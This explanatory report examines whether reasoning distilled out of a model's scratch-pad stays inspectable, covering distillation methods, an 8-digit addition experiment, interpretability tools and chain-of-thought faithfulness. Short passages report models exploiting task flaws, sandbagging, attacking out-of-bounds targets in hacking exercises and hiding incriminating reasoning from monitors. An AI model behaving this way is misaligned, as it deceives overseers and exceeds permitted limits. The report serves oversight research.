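# Whether reasoning distilled into a model can still be inspected once its scratch-pad is removed

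## What does it mean to distil away a scratch-pad, and to inspect what remains?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It usually does better on arithmetic and other multi-step problems if it writes out the steps before its answer. Researchers call these written steps a scratch-pad or a chain of thought. Writing them takes time and computing power, but further training can teach a model to skip them and answer at once. Distilling away a scratch-pad means training a model in this way. If the training works, the model carries out the multi-step computation it once wrote down in the numbers inside the network, which is called internalised reasoning. Anyone who wants to know how the model reached an answer then has to examine those numbers, using methods from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks compute internally.

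### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of network introduced in 2017. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how transformers work for non-experts. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

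A layer adds to the hidden state and does not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after layer ℓ as a sum:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to earlier positions, but not later ones, and copies information across accordingly. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position on its own. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The program running the model converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to choose the next token. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, yields one token. To get another, the program appends that token to the input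 and runs the network again.

Each forward pass of a language model goes through the same number of layers, whether the question is 2 + 2 or a ten-digit product. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suspected that this at least partly explained why the large models of the time failed at long addition and at predicting what a short program would output. Without changing the architecture, they trained models to write intermediate results into what they named a scratchpad. On evaluating polynomials, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters got 31.8% right when it answered directly and 50.7% when it wrote out the steps. But when models had only 374 human-written programming tasks to train on, writing out the steps lowered their accuracy at predicting the programs' outputs from 10% to 5%.

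### What a written step does

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) use 12 × 34 as their example in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. Long multiplication splits it into 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. They write every number backwards, units first, because this makes the steps easier for a model to predict. Given 2 1 × 4 3, a model with a scratch-pad writes 8 4 + 0 6 3 before answering 8 0 4, while a model that answers directly writes only 8 0 4.

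In the written version, the digits of 48 and 360 are already in the input when the model starts on the answer, and attention heads can fetch them. In the direct version, if the network uses 48 and 360 at all, it has to form them in its hidden states and combine them during the few passes that produce the answer.

The written steps thus serve as working memory. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A written token re-enters at the first layer, and Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a standard transformer this is the only way for a result from a late layer to reach an early one. Any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the scratch-pad. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare the model to a person whose memory vanishes every ten seconds and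 who solves a problem by adding one word to a whiteboard before each lapse. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers had to multiply out sequences of elements of a finite group, using a generalised form of ordinary multiplication. They were right at every input length with the steps written, but their accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters erased the steps.

The steps also record how the model reached its answer. If a model writes 48 + 350 and answers 398, a reader can see which product is wrong, not just that the answer is. Nye and colleagues found this useful for identifying common errors.

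Researchers disagree about how well a scratch-pad records a model's computation. Levy and colleagues think it is a poor record, and use the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each term depends on all the earlier ones, to argue the point. One program computes the sixth term by writing 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs all of these values, but the list does not determine how it got from one to the next. Another program could compute two terms at a time and write down only the second. A third could add ten to everything it writes and subtract it again on reading, so that its notes run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Levy and colleagues call a scratch-pad plausible if it sets out a valid path to the answer and faithful if the computation took that path, so a scratch-pad can be plausible without being faithful. They want researchers to decode the steps as machine state instead of reading them as English.

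Korbak and colleagues agree that the record is incomplete, but they expect people to understand it by default, since models learn from human text to use words much as humans do. They point to models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. The disagreement matters less for long multiplication than for free prose, because the trainers dictate the steps, so 8 4 stands for 48 with its digits reversed. Even then, the steps don't show how the network arrived at 48, so an auditor who loses the scratch-pad loses a record that was already partial.

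### Three ways to lose the steps

In classical distillation a teacher model labels a set of inputs, and a different model, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, start with a single model in both roles. As teacher it sees detailed instructions and writes a scratch-pad; as student it sees little more than the question. The training maximises

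log P(f(y) | x)

where x is the student's short prompt, y is everything the teacher wrote, and f is an "answer extractor" that discards all but the final answer. For 12 × 34, the teacher writes 48 + 360 and then 408, and the student trains on the pair "12 × 34" and "408". This is context distillation. The motive was cost, since instructions and scratch-pad together can be more than ten times as long as the question, and one of the test cases was 8-digit addition.

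Context distillation is the simplest case of training only on final answers. Developers can refine it by selecting which answers to train on. The survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that keeps a training example only if the model's answers to it agree with one another, including when the question is reworded.

Something similar can happen by accident. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) took four open-weight models that normally write a separate block of reasoning and fine-tuned them on chemistry answers that lacked one. In two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of chemistry responses with a valid reasoning block fell to 0%, while accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. However, the training answers did contain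 short explanations, so the experiment shows that the reasoning block disappeared but not that the models now do the same reasoning internally.

A developer can also remove the steps gradually. Deng and colleagues begin with a model that writes the whole scratch-pad, delete the first token of the scratch-pad from the training data, train until the model adapts, and then delete the next. For 12 × 34, the six tokens of 8 4 + 0 6 3 disappear one after another until only the question and answer remain. They call this stepwise internalisation. They prefer it because written steps teach the model the method during training, as well as holding intermediate results while it answers. Gradual removal keeps the first benefit and loses only the second, whereas training on questions and answers alone provides neither. GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, reached 99% on nine-digit multiplication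 after gradual removal and 0% after training on answers alone.

The remaining route replaces the written steps with latent vectors, which are hidden states fed back into the model as its next input in place of written tokens. Li and colleagues describe two methods, Coconut and CODI, that train a model to reason this way. The intermediate result 48 in 12 × 34 might then be encoded as a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, perhaps mixed with other information. In the other two routes, the model answers directly and has to fit its work into the passes that produce the answer. A model with latent vectors gets extra passes, and results from late layers can still return to early ones, so it keeps its working memory but no longer in a readable form.

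"Reasoning distillation" usually refers to a different process, in which the student keeps its scratch-pad. In the standard pipeline, as *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, a large teacher generates questions, reasoning and answers, and a smaller student trains on all three. The student still writes out its steps, sometimes at needless length because the teacher did. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) calls training on the full reasoning "System-2 distillation" and training on the final answer alone "System-1 distillation". Models with "distill" in their names, such as the small ones derived from DeepSeek-R1, are normally products of System-2 distillation, and an auditor can read their scratch-pads like any other model's.

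### Readable and checkable

Calling a procedure inspectable can mean that it is readable, so an outsider can recover its intermediate values or steps, or that it is checkable, so an outsider can establish that the recovered procedure produced the answer and can tell where it will fail. Suppose a model answers 12 × 34 directly. Finding the partial products 48 and 360 in its hidden states would make the multiplication readable. To check it, an outsider would have to show, for instance, that changing the internal 48 to 58 changes the answer from 408 to 418, and that the procedure predicts which products the model gets wrong.

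A network can hold information that it never uses, so being able to read information from its hidden states is not enough to check its reasoning. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) documents this in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, the count was easy to extract from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but swapping those states for others no longer affected the model's output. In the middle layers, swapping the states changed the output, although little information about the count could be extracted from them. An investigator looking at the middle layers would therefore know which states the answer depends on, but not what procedure the model follows. This allows at best a partial check, because there is no stated procedure to compare with the model's errors.

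A correct answer does not show which procedure a model used, either. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on multi-step questions that models answer without writing out any steps. In some of these studies, the intermediate result appears in the early layers and later layers use it. The survey also describes a study of arithmetic in which models had learned to treat the order of operations as irrelevant. They answered correctly on problems with a fixed layout but failed once the experimenters shuffled the premises. An auditor who assumed those models followed the textbook procedure would have been wrong about where they fail. Written steps present the same problem, as the Catalan example shows, because reading them does not establish whether they produced the answer.

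### Four tools for looking inside

The logit lens and probes read hidden states without altering them. Activation patching and ablation alter the network's internal state and measure the effect on the output.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix, which normally acts only on the last layer, to earlier hidden states to show which vocabulary tokens each state is closest to. When Lincroft and colleagues applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the top token for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" was "France", and "Paris" was third. A result like this shows that the information is present, but not whether later layers use it. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since middle layers may store it in a format that the unembedding matrix does not fit. The tuned lens refines this method by learning a correction for each layer so that the readings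 better match the model's final output. However, Barez and colleagues report that it skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does, which is a serious drawback when looking for an intermediate result, such as the 48 in a calculation that ends in 408.

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from hidden states, such as the product of 12 and the units digit of the other number. High accuracy means that the quantity can be decoded from those states, but not that the model uses it. A powerful enough probe may even compute the quantity itself: if the hidden states contain 12 and 4, the probe can learn to multiply them. To guard against this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does, or they can prefer linear probes, which have little capacity for computation. A probe's failure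 is also only weak evidence that the quantity is absent, because the hidden states may contain it in a form too complicated for the probe to decode.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. The first pass runs a source prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in"), the second runs a target prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), and the third reruns the target with one state copied from the source. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the copied state was enough to cause the change in that context. In the multiplication example, an auditor could copy a state from 13 × 34 into a run on 12 × 34. If the state carries only the units product, which is 52 instead of 48, the answer should change from 408 to 412. The auditor can use patching to test for a procedure because the procedure predicts a specific change like this one.

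The direction of copying determines what patching tests. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a state from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and the reverse tests whether it is necessary. In the guide's worked example, the sufficiency test finds a single neuron and the necessity test finds three components. Patching can also mislead, because the copied state may carry other information with it, or may conflict with the rest of the run and put the network in conditions that never arise in normal use.

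Ablation switches a component off to see what the model can no longer do. The bluntest form sets an attention head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a gentler form, mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a dataset and is less likely to create abnormal states. If performance collapses, the model needed the component, but the collapse alone doesn't show what the component computed. A component may still matter even when removing it has no effect, because networks contain backups that can take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads among the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone identified the eight only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.60 where guessing scores 0.5. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the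 main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

Each tool has a different blind spot, so evidence that a model uses a particular procedure is stronger when several tools agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, sets four conditions: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, replacing the circuit with a simpler one should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used in the analysis. Few findings meet all four. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a set of components researchers have identified as responsible for a behaviour, typically explains 60–80% of the variance in that behaviour. Components outside the circuit may be handling the edge cases, which an auditor most needs to know about.

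## What did the 8-digit addition experiment show?

The addition experiment by Snell and colleagues is one of the simplest cases in which a model stopped writing out its steps and still got most answers right. They trained a small model to use a scratch-pad format that Nye and colleagues had designed a year earlier, then trained the same model to answer without it.

### Adding with a scratch-pad

For 29 + 57, the scratch-pad has four lines:

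```
2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0
2 + 5 , 6 C: 1
, 8 6 C: 0
0 8 6
```

Each of the first three lines lists the digits still to be added, then a comma, then the digits of the answer so far, with the carry after the letter C. The second line shows the result of 9 + 7 = 16, which leaves a 6 and a carry of 1. The third shows the result of 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, with no carry. The last line puts the final carry in front, and the model then gives its answer, 8 6. A reader who can add single digits can check every line against the one above it.

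Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote out the steps on a scratch-pad could add, while models that answered directly could not, even at 1 billion parameters. On sums of nine and ten digits, the direct models failed completely, while the scratch-pad models improved steadily with size. Nye and colleagues suggest that one reason is that writing removes small errors. A written carry is either 0 or 1, so a slight error in computing it disappears once the model writes the right digit. Inside a network, a carry could have a value between 0 and 1, and the error could grow from column to column.

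### Training on the answers alone

To run context distillation, a developer supplies a distribution of questions D and two templates, T_teacher and T_student, which turn a question into the teacher's prompt and the student's shorter one. With f as the answer extractor, training adjusts the student's weights to maximise

E over x ~ D, y ~ P_teacher( · | T_teacher(x) ) of log P_student( f(y) | T_student(x) )

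E is the average over many questions x and teacher responses y. Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's final answers from the student's short prompt. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, illustrates this with 11 + 41. The teacher's prompt includes a worked example, 24 + 17, and an instruction to give the reasoning before the answer. The teacher writes out the addition column by column and ends with 5 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem and an instruction to calculate it, and the student is trained to produce 5 2.

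The student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each answer token, which Snell and colleagues estimated from 100 samples. These probably teach the student little about how to add, because by the time the teacher answers, the digits are already in the scratch-pad and it only has to copy them. So hardly anything about the steps reaches the student through the training data. A calculator could have produced nearly the same question-answer pairs, with fewer mistakes. In the gradual method of Deng and colleagues, the model does train on the written steps before they are removed. The small student in the addition experiment did, however, start with weights copied from the teacher, which had already learned to write out column addition.

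### From 0% to 95%

The experiment used T5-small, one of the smallest models in Google's T5 family of language models. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 sums with scratch-pads to serve as the teacher. The distillation questions involved adding numbers of one to eight digits, and the test used 10,000 sums that were not in the training data.

| Model | Writes steps in the test? | Accuracy |
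|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | 93% |
| Student before distillation | No | 0% |
| Student after distillation | No | 95% |
| Baseline: scratch-pads first, then direct answers | No | 72% |
| Baseline: scratch-pads and direct answers as separate tasks | No | 61% |

The distilled student used one eighth as many tokens as the teacher. Its exact score was 94.7%, slightly above the teacher's, although Snell and colleagues generally treat the teacher's accuracy as a ceiling. The student evidently didn't copy all the teacher's mistakes.

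These figures rule out a memorised table of answers. There are 10 quadrillion ordered pairs of numbers below 100 million, and no training run could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so the student must have learned something that works on new sums.

The scores are weaker evidence that the scratch-pad taught the student to add. The 72% baseline also trained on scratch-pads first and on bare answers afterwards, so exposure to the steps can't by itself explain the distilled student's 23-point lead. The lead may come from the answers, because the distilled student learned from its teacher's probabilities, and a teacher can label as many new sums as a developer generates. Snell and colleagues state that the baselines used the same amount of training data, but not whether that amount includes the sums the teacher labelled.

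The experiment did not include a control T5-small trained only on questions and correct answers, with no scratch-pad at any stage. Deng and colleagues ran that control for multiplication, where it scored 0%, but the same result can't be assumed for addition. The direct models in the earlier experiment by Nye and colleagues failed, but they can't replace this control because they had a different architecture and trained for about 1.6 passes over their data, while the T5-small baselines trained for at least 1,000. Other transformers have learned to add directly. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that many two- and three-layer networks trained from scratch on sums of 5 to 15 digits exceeded 99.999% accuracy.

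The student missed roughly 530 of the 10,000 sums, but there is no breakdown of those mistakes by length or by carries. Snell and colleagues describe the questions as uniform over all possible sums of one to eight digits. Taken literally, this means both numbers have eight digits in about 81% of the questions, because nine in ten numbers below 100 million have eight digits. If they instead drew each length equally often, eight-digit sums would be a small part of the test, and the student could be getting a large share of them wrong.

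### A larger model and word problems

Snell and colleagues repeated the experiment on TK-Instruct, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters that they had trained to follow instructions. The model could not learn to use the addition scratch-pad from a few examples in its prompt, so they again fine-tuned a teacher on 500 written-out sums, mixed with other tasks. The teacher reached 97% accuracy on 2,000 new sums. They then trained the student on 10,000 of the teacher's answers, mixed with 65,536 examples of other tasks so that it would not forget them. The student's accuracy at direct 8-digit addition rose from 1% to 17%.

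That is a weak result for a much larger model with a better teacher. There are at least two possible reasons. This student started from the original TK-Instruct rather than the teacher's weights, so it had no practice with addition scratch-pads to build on. It also made only three passes over its training sums. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show which mattered. If it was the head start, the T5-small student may have reused some of what it learned while writing out steps, but if it was the length of training, we can't conclude anything about the steps from this result.

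The same student's accuracy rose from 17% to 30% on simple word problems, such as how many turkeys two people have altogether if one has 7 and the other has 2. So what it learned was not tied to the format of the training questions. But the student may have become more inclined to add the two numbers in a question, rather than better at adding them, and the word problems do not distinguish between the two.

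### What "internalise" covers

Snell and colleagues describe the rise in accuracy from 0% to 94.7% as "implying that context distillation internalizes step-by-step reasoning". This is true if "internalise" means that the benefit of the scratch-pad remains after it is removed. They often use the word in that sense, as when they complain that a model's gains disappear without the helpful prompt. Accuracy alone cannot support the much larger claim that the network now works through the columns in its hidden states, and they never examined the student's internal workings.

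They compare distillation to typing a friend's phone number until it becomes a habit. Someone who types from habit no longer recalls the digits one by one, so the analogy doesn't require the practised skill to consist of the original steps done silently either.

### Three procedures that fit the result

In 445 + 258 = 703, the scratch-pad starts with the units, 5 + 8 = 13, and reaches the hundreds last, but the student has to write the hundreds digit first. That digit is 7 rather than 6 only because the units carry a 1 into the tens, which raises the tens sum from 9 to 10 and carries a 1 into the hundreds. The student must therefore work out or guess the carries before it writes anything.

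The small student might do this by running the column procedure internally, from right to left, one carry after another. This is plausible because its starting weights already supported a written version, but it would have to compute every carry before producing its first digit. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, suspect that models use different mechanisms for scratch-pads and direct answers, because scratch-pads begin with the lowest digit and direct answers with the highest. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 sums, it did worse at long addition with scratch-pads than with direct answers, which they attribute to this mismatch. Training on written steps also doesn't guarantee that a model learns the order of those steps. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracks the order in which transformers learn the digits of a sum and finds that it differs from the human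 order. The difference persisted in larger models and with two scratch-pad formats.

The student might instead have found a different procedure that is just as exact. The small networks in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* work from left to right, the reverse of the order taught at school, and get the right answer every time. They find which columns produce a carry by themselves, then combine these results to find which carries reach further. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical example for the task of deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. A written scratch-pad handles the bits one step at a time. After training removes the steps, the network combines the bits in parallel, with each layer doing one level of a tree. The proof keeps blank positions where the steps used to be, so this network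 has more room to work in than the addition student had.

The student might instead use an approximation that is usually right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that several language models, including Llama-3, predict a carry from only the next column to the right. In 445 + 258 = 703, the tens column adds up to 9, so whether it produces a carry depends on the ones column. A model that looks only at the tens could easily begin its answer with 6 instead of 7. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) explains language models' arithmetic more generally as a combination of many rules of thumb. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so a model can ignore them and still score well. The student's 5% error rate fits an approximation, but it also fits an exact procedure that the network executes imperfectly, especially since about 7% of the teacher's answers were wrong.

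### Tests that could separate them

Hu and colleagues show that testing a model on randomly chosen sums can miss large gaps in what it can do. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to add numbers from 0 to 99 directly. When they set aside a random 30% of the sums for testing, it scored 100%. They then set aside a square block of sums instead, with both numbers close to 50. The block held only 441 of about 10,000 sums, so the model had more training data than before. It still got sums near the edge of the block right, but failed towards the middle, where the training data had no similar sums. A model following the rules of addition would have got those right too.

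Scratch-pads changed the pattern of GPT-2's failures to generalise but did not eliminate them. A model that wrote out its steps could do 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, because no training sum had required 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. The written steps let Hu and colleagues identify exactly which operation was missing, whereas they could only map where the model that answered directly failed.

The closest recent successor to the addition experiment found a similar gap on another task. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. The teacher, which reasoned at length, solved 92% of the ordinary problems. A student trained only on finished solutions solved 88.7%, using about 70 tokens where the teacher used about 6,000. On harder graphs that needed six colours, the teacher solved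 45% and the student 11.4%. Tests on ordinary graphs alone would have suggested that the student had absorbed nearly all of the teacher's method.

Kalwar and colleagues also tried a newer form of distillation, in which the student writes its own responses and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to train instructions and accumulated experience into a model. In Kalwar and colleagues' test with all of the reasoning removed, the student failed at graph colouring, scoring about 12%. It scored about 92% on grade-school word problems, but this is not evidence of silent reasoning, because the student still wrote out a worked solution and had scored 86% before any distillation.

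Another possible test is to restore the missing text. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that distilled models can get questions wrong that they had answered correctly when they are given back the instructions or reasoning that training had made unnecessary. A student model that had simply internalized the written procedure might be expected to cope with seeing it again, but the failure could also occur because the prompt is unlike those in training.

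Snell and colleagues applied none of these tests to the addition student and report no results on nine-digit sums. No later study appears to have examined the hidden states of an addition model distilled in this way. Snell presents the experiment again in his 2026 dissertation, with the same figures and the same inference from accuracy. Even without access to the weights, sorting the roughly 530 wrong answers by where the carries fell in each sum would help show whether the student was approximating.

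## What can an auditor no longer check once the steps are gone?

The small T5 student lost no accuracy when it stopped writing out its sums. It got 95% right, against 93% for its teacher. But an auditor usually also wants to know what went wrong in the other 5%, and anyone relying on the model needs some idea of which inputs it will get wrong.

### Finding faults and correcting them

Suppose a model answers 445 + 258 with 603 instead of 703. If it wrote out the columns, a reader can find the first line that doesn't follow from the one above, such as a tens column where the model worked out 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 but recorded no carry. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model lost that carry or misread 445 as 345, since 345 + 258 is 603.

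A right answer can also hide mistakes. On the same sum, a model could forget the carry from 5 + 8 and then treat 4 + 5 as 10. The errors cancel out, giving the correct answer, 703. Anyone reading the scratch-pad would see both errors, but an auditor who checks only the answer would mark it correct.

A trainer can also correct reasoning that is written down. Process supervision rewards the reasoning itself, for instance for using valid steps, which is impossible if the model writes none. In the addition experiment, the student trained only on the teacher's final answers, so an answer reached by luck counted as much as one reached properly. But Korbak and colleagues warn that process supervision may make the written steps a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

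Outside arithmetic, the steps may be the best evidence of what a model was trying to do. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Such a model would be hard to distinguish from one that lacks the ability if an auditor could see only its actions. The report also describes simulated hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute found Astra attacking targets that were out of bounds. The institute's testers could read the chain of thought, and they examined a subset of runs chosen as likely to show this behaviour. Astra had considered the limits of the task in every one of those runs, so it had not overlooked them.

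Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of a possible test in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting. Apollo couldn't compare this with the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. It used the older GPT-5.5 instead, for which the figure was 27.7%.

### Two hundred cases or ten quadrillion

Each column in the addition scratch-pad depends on two digits and an incoming carry, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. An auditor can test all 200 once, or test them in each of eight positions with 1,600 checks. If the model passes and copies digits reliably from line to line, it will add any two eight-digit numbers correctly. The auditor must test every case, because a single missing case was enough to make Hu and colleagues' GPT-2 model fail on 47 + 48.

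A student that answers directly doesn't write out the columns, so the auditor can only test it on whole sums. There are 10 quadrillion possible pairs of numbers. If the student got all of 10,000 random sums right, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow an error rate of up to 0.03%, or about 3 trillion pairs.

Random tests are especially likely to miss failures on long carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 add up to 10 or more, so a column of random digits creates its own carry with probability 0.45. Another 10 pairs add up to exactly 9, so with probability 0.1 a column will pass on a carry only if it receives one.

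Imagine a student that adds perfectly except when a carry has to cross two or more neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. The carry can start in any of the six lowest columns, so the chance of failure is about

6 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 0.027

and the student scores 97%, which is better than the T5 student did. The same calculation for other lengths shows how quickly the failures disappear from view.

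| 9-columns in a row that the carry must cross (at least) | Share of random sums | Expected number in a test of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 2,855 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 269 |
| 3 | 0.22% | 22 |
| 4 | 0.018% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0014% | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.00009% | 0.009 |
| 7 | 0.0000045% | 0.0005 |

A student that could not carry across a column whose digits sum to 9 would score about 71%. If Snell and colleagues drew their test questions uniformly, as they describe, the T5 student must be able to carry across one such column at least some of the time. Its score does not rule out failure when a carry must cross two or more.

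The longest possible chain of carries starts in the units and runs through all seven higher columns, as in 12,345,678 + 87,654,322 = 100,000,000. Although 450 million pairs of numbers produce such a chain, it occurs in only about one random sum in 22 million, so a test of 10,000 sums has roughly one chance in 2,200 of including it.

A targeted test can only check for weaknesses the auditor has already thought of. An auditor who suspects trouble with carries can write sums that require carrying. But that idea comes from knowing how column addition works, and a student model that uses another method may fail elsewhere. The GPT-2 model that answered directly failed on numbers close to 50, which nobody would pick out as hard.

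### Do the written steps show the real reasoning?

Models often don't use the steps they write, although the comparison so far has assumed that they do. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) cites *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that chains of thought often misrepresent how a model reached its answer. If so, the scratch-pad an auditor loses may have been a plausible but inaccurate account of the model's reasoning.

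One way to test whether a chain of thought reveals what influenced an answer is to plant a cue in the question, confirm that it changes the model's answers, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. OpenAI ran such tests on Astra. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of it. Still, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

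Models can also give unfaithful reasoning without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports cases on standard benchmarks. For example, some models gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

Other experimenters cut the chain of thought short or insert errors into it. In work that *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reviews, models could still reach the correct answer after these edits, so in those cases the answer can't have depended entirely on the written steps. A more recent review, *Lie to Me* (2026), concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single faithfulness score for a model may not mean much.

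A model can pass a test of faithfulness without using the method it writes down. *Position* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful if changing the factors it names as decisive changes the model's behaviour in the way the reasoning implies. Suppose a scratch-pad for 445 + 258 attributes the 7 in the hundreds column to a carry that began in the units. Changing 258 to 253 removes that carry, so the hundreds digit should drop to 6. But any model that adds correctly will pass this test, whatever method it uses, because 445 + 253 is 698. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* notes a similar criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank, who think existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside.

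### Steps a model needs and steps it can do without

Models don't always need the reasoning steps they write. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between necessity, when a model can't do a task without thinking out loud, and propensity, when it could answer directly but writes out its reasoning anyway. They point out that tests of faithfulness usually rely on simple questions and don't separate the two. If a model can answer a multiple-choice question without written reasoning, its unfaithfulness there is weak evidence of how it would behave on a task it can't do without writing.

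Comparing accuracy with and without the steps gives a rough idea of which situation applies. Liu and colleagues chose three puzzles that the small model Qwen3-4B could rarely solve directly. Its accuracy on date calculations, for example, was 15% without a chain of thought and 93% with one. Similarly, the T5 student got no sums right without the addition scratch-pad before distillation.

If a model needs the steps to reach its answer, some of the information behind that answer must pass through them. But a reader may not be able to understand that information, and the text may not contain everything relevant. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write only harmless-looking reasoning on a hard task while the incriminating part remains in its hidden states.

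Distillation takes away even this limited assurance. The T5 model no longer had to write out the columns to get the right answer. If an auditor had the student retrained to show its working, that wouldn't restore the assurance, because the student might still reach its answer some other way and only write the columns alongside it. Frontier models are also getting better at answering without written reasoning, so the steps are necessary for fewer tasks.

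### When the text stays but the reasoning has left it

Between a working scratch-pad and none at all, there is a half-way case in which the model still writes something but the words no longer carry the reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe three forms of this:

- In post-hoc rationalisation, the model settles on its answer before or early in the chain of thought, and the rest is justification.
- In encoded reasoning, the text does carry the work, but in a private code, such as ordinary words standing for numbers.
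- In internalised reasoning, the model computes the answer in its hidden states while it writes irrelevant text.

Their third category is narrower than internalised reasoning, because the model still gets extra forward passes from the filler tokens. They cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models kept their accuracy after training replaced their written reasoning with rows of dots.

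The three forms call for different tests. Liu and colleagues propose three scores, each of which compares the probability of the model's answer before and after a change to the chain of thought. Necessity measures what happens when an instruction tells the model to skip its reasoning:

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

Here p is the probability of the answer after the original chain of thought, and q is its probability without one. The score is 0 if the two are equal and approaches 1 as q falls towards zero. Substantivity uses the same formula, but q is the probability after the experimenters replace the chain of thought with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated problem. For paraphrasability, another model rewords the chain of thought without changing its meaning. The sign is reversed, so a negative score means the rewording lowered the answer's probability.

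| Chain of thought | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Post-hoc | About 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

To test the scores, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model, to show each fault. For the internalised version, they trained it on 5,000 examples per puzzle that paired a correct answer with reasoning from a different puzzle. For example, a question about a string of ones and zeros might come with reasoning about calendar dates. As training went on, each faulty model moved away from the healthy one on the score designed to catch its fault. The signals were not always steady, and on one puzzle the sign of encoding was clearest early in training and then faded.

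These were easy cases. The post-hoc model had the correct answer in its prompt, even during the necessity test, so it didn't need to reason. The internalised model wrote irrelevant text, so replacing it with other irrelevant text was unlikely to make much difference. It is unclear whether the scores would detect a milder fault that arose by itself.

The formula can also exaggerate how much a model needs its steps. If the probability of the answer falls from 99% to 90% without the chain of thought, the necessity score is 0.83, even though the model would still nearly always give the same answer. Liu and colleagues add that removing or replacing the text can inflate the scores because it may put the model in an unfamiliar situation, especially if the model trained heavily on one format. It would help an auditor to look at plain accuracy alongside the scores.

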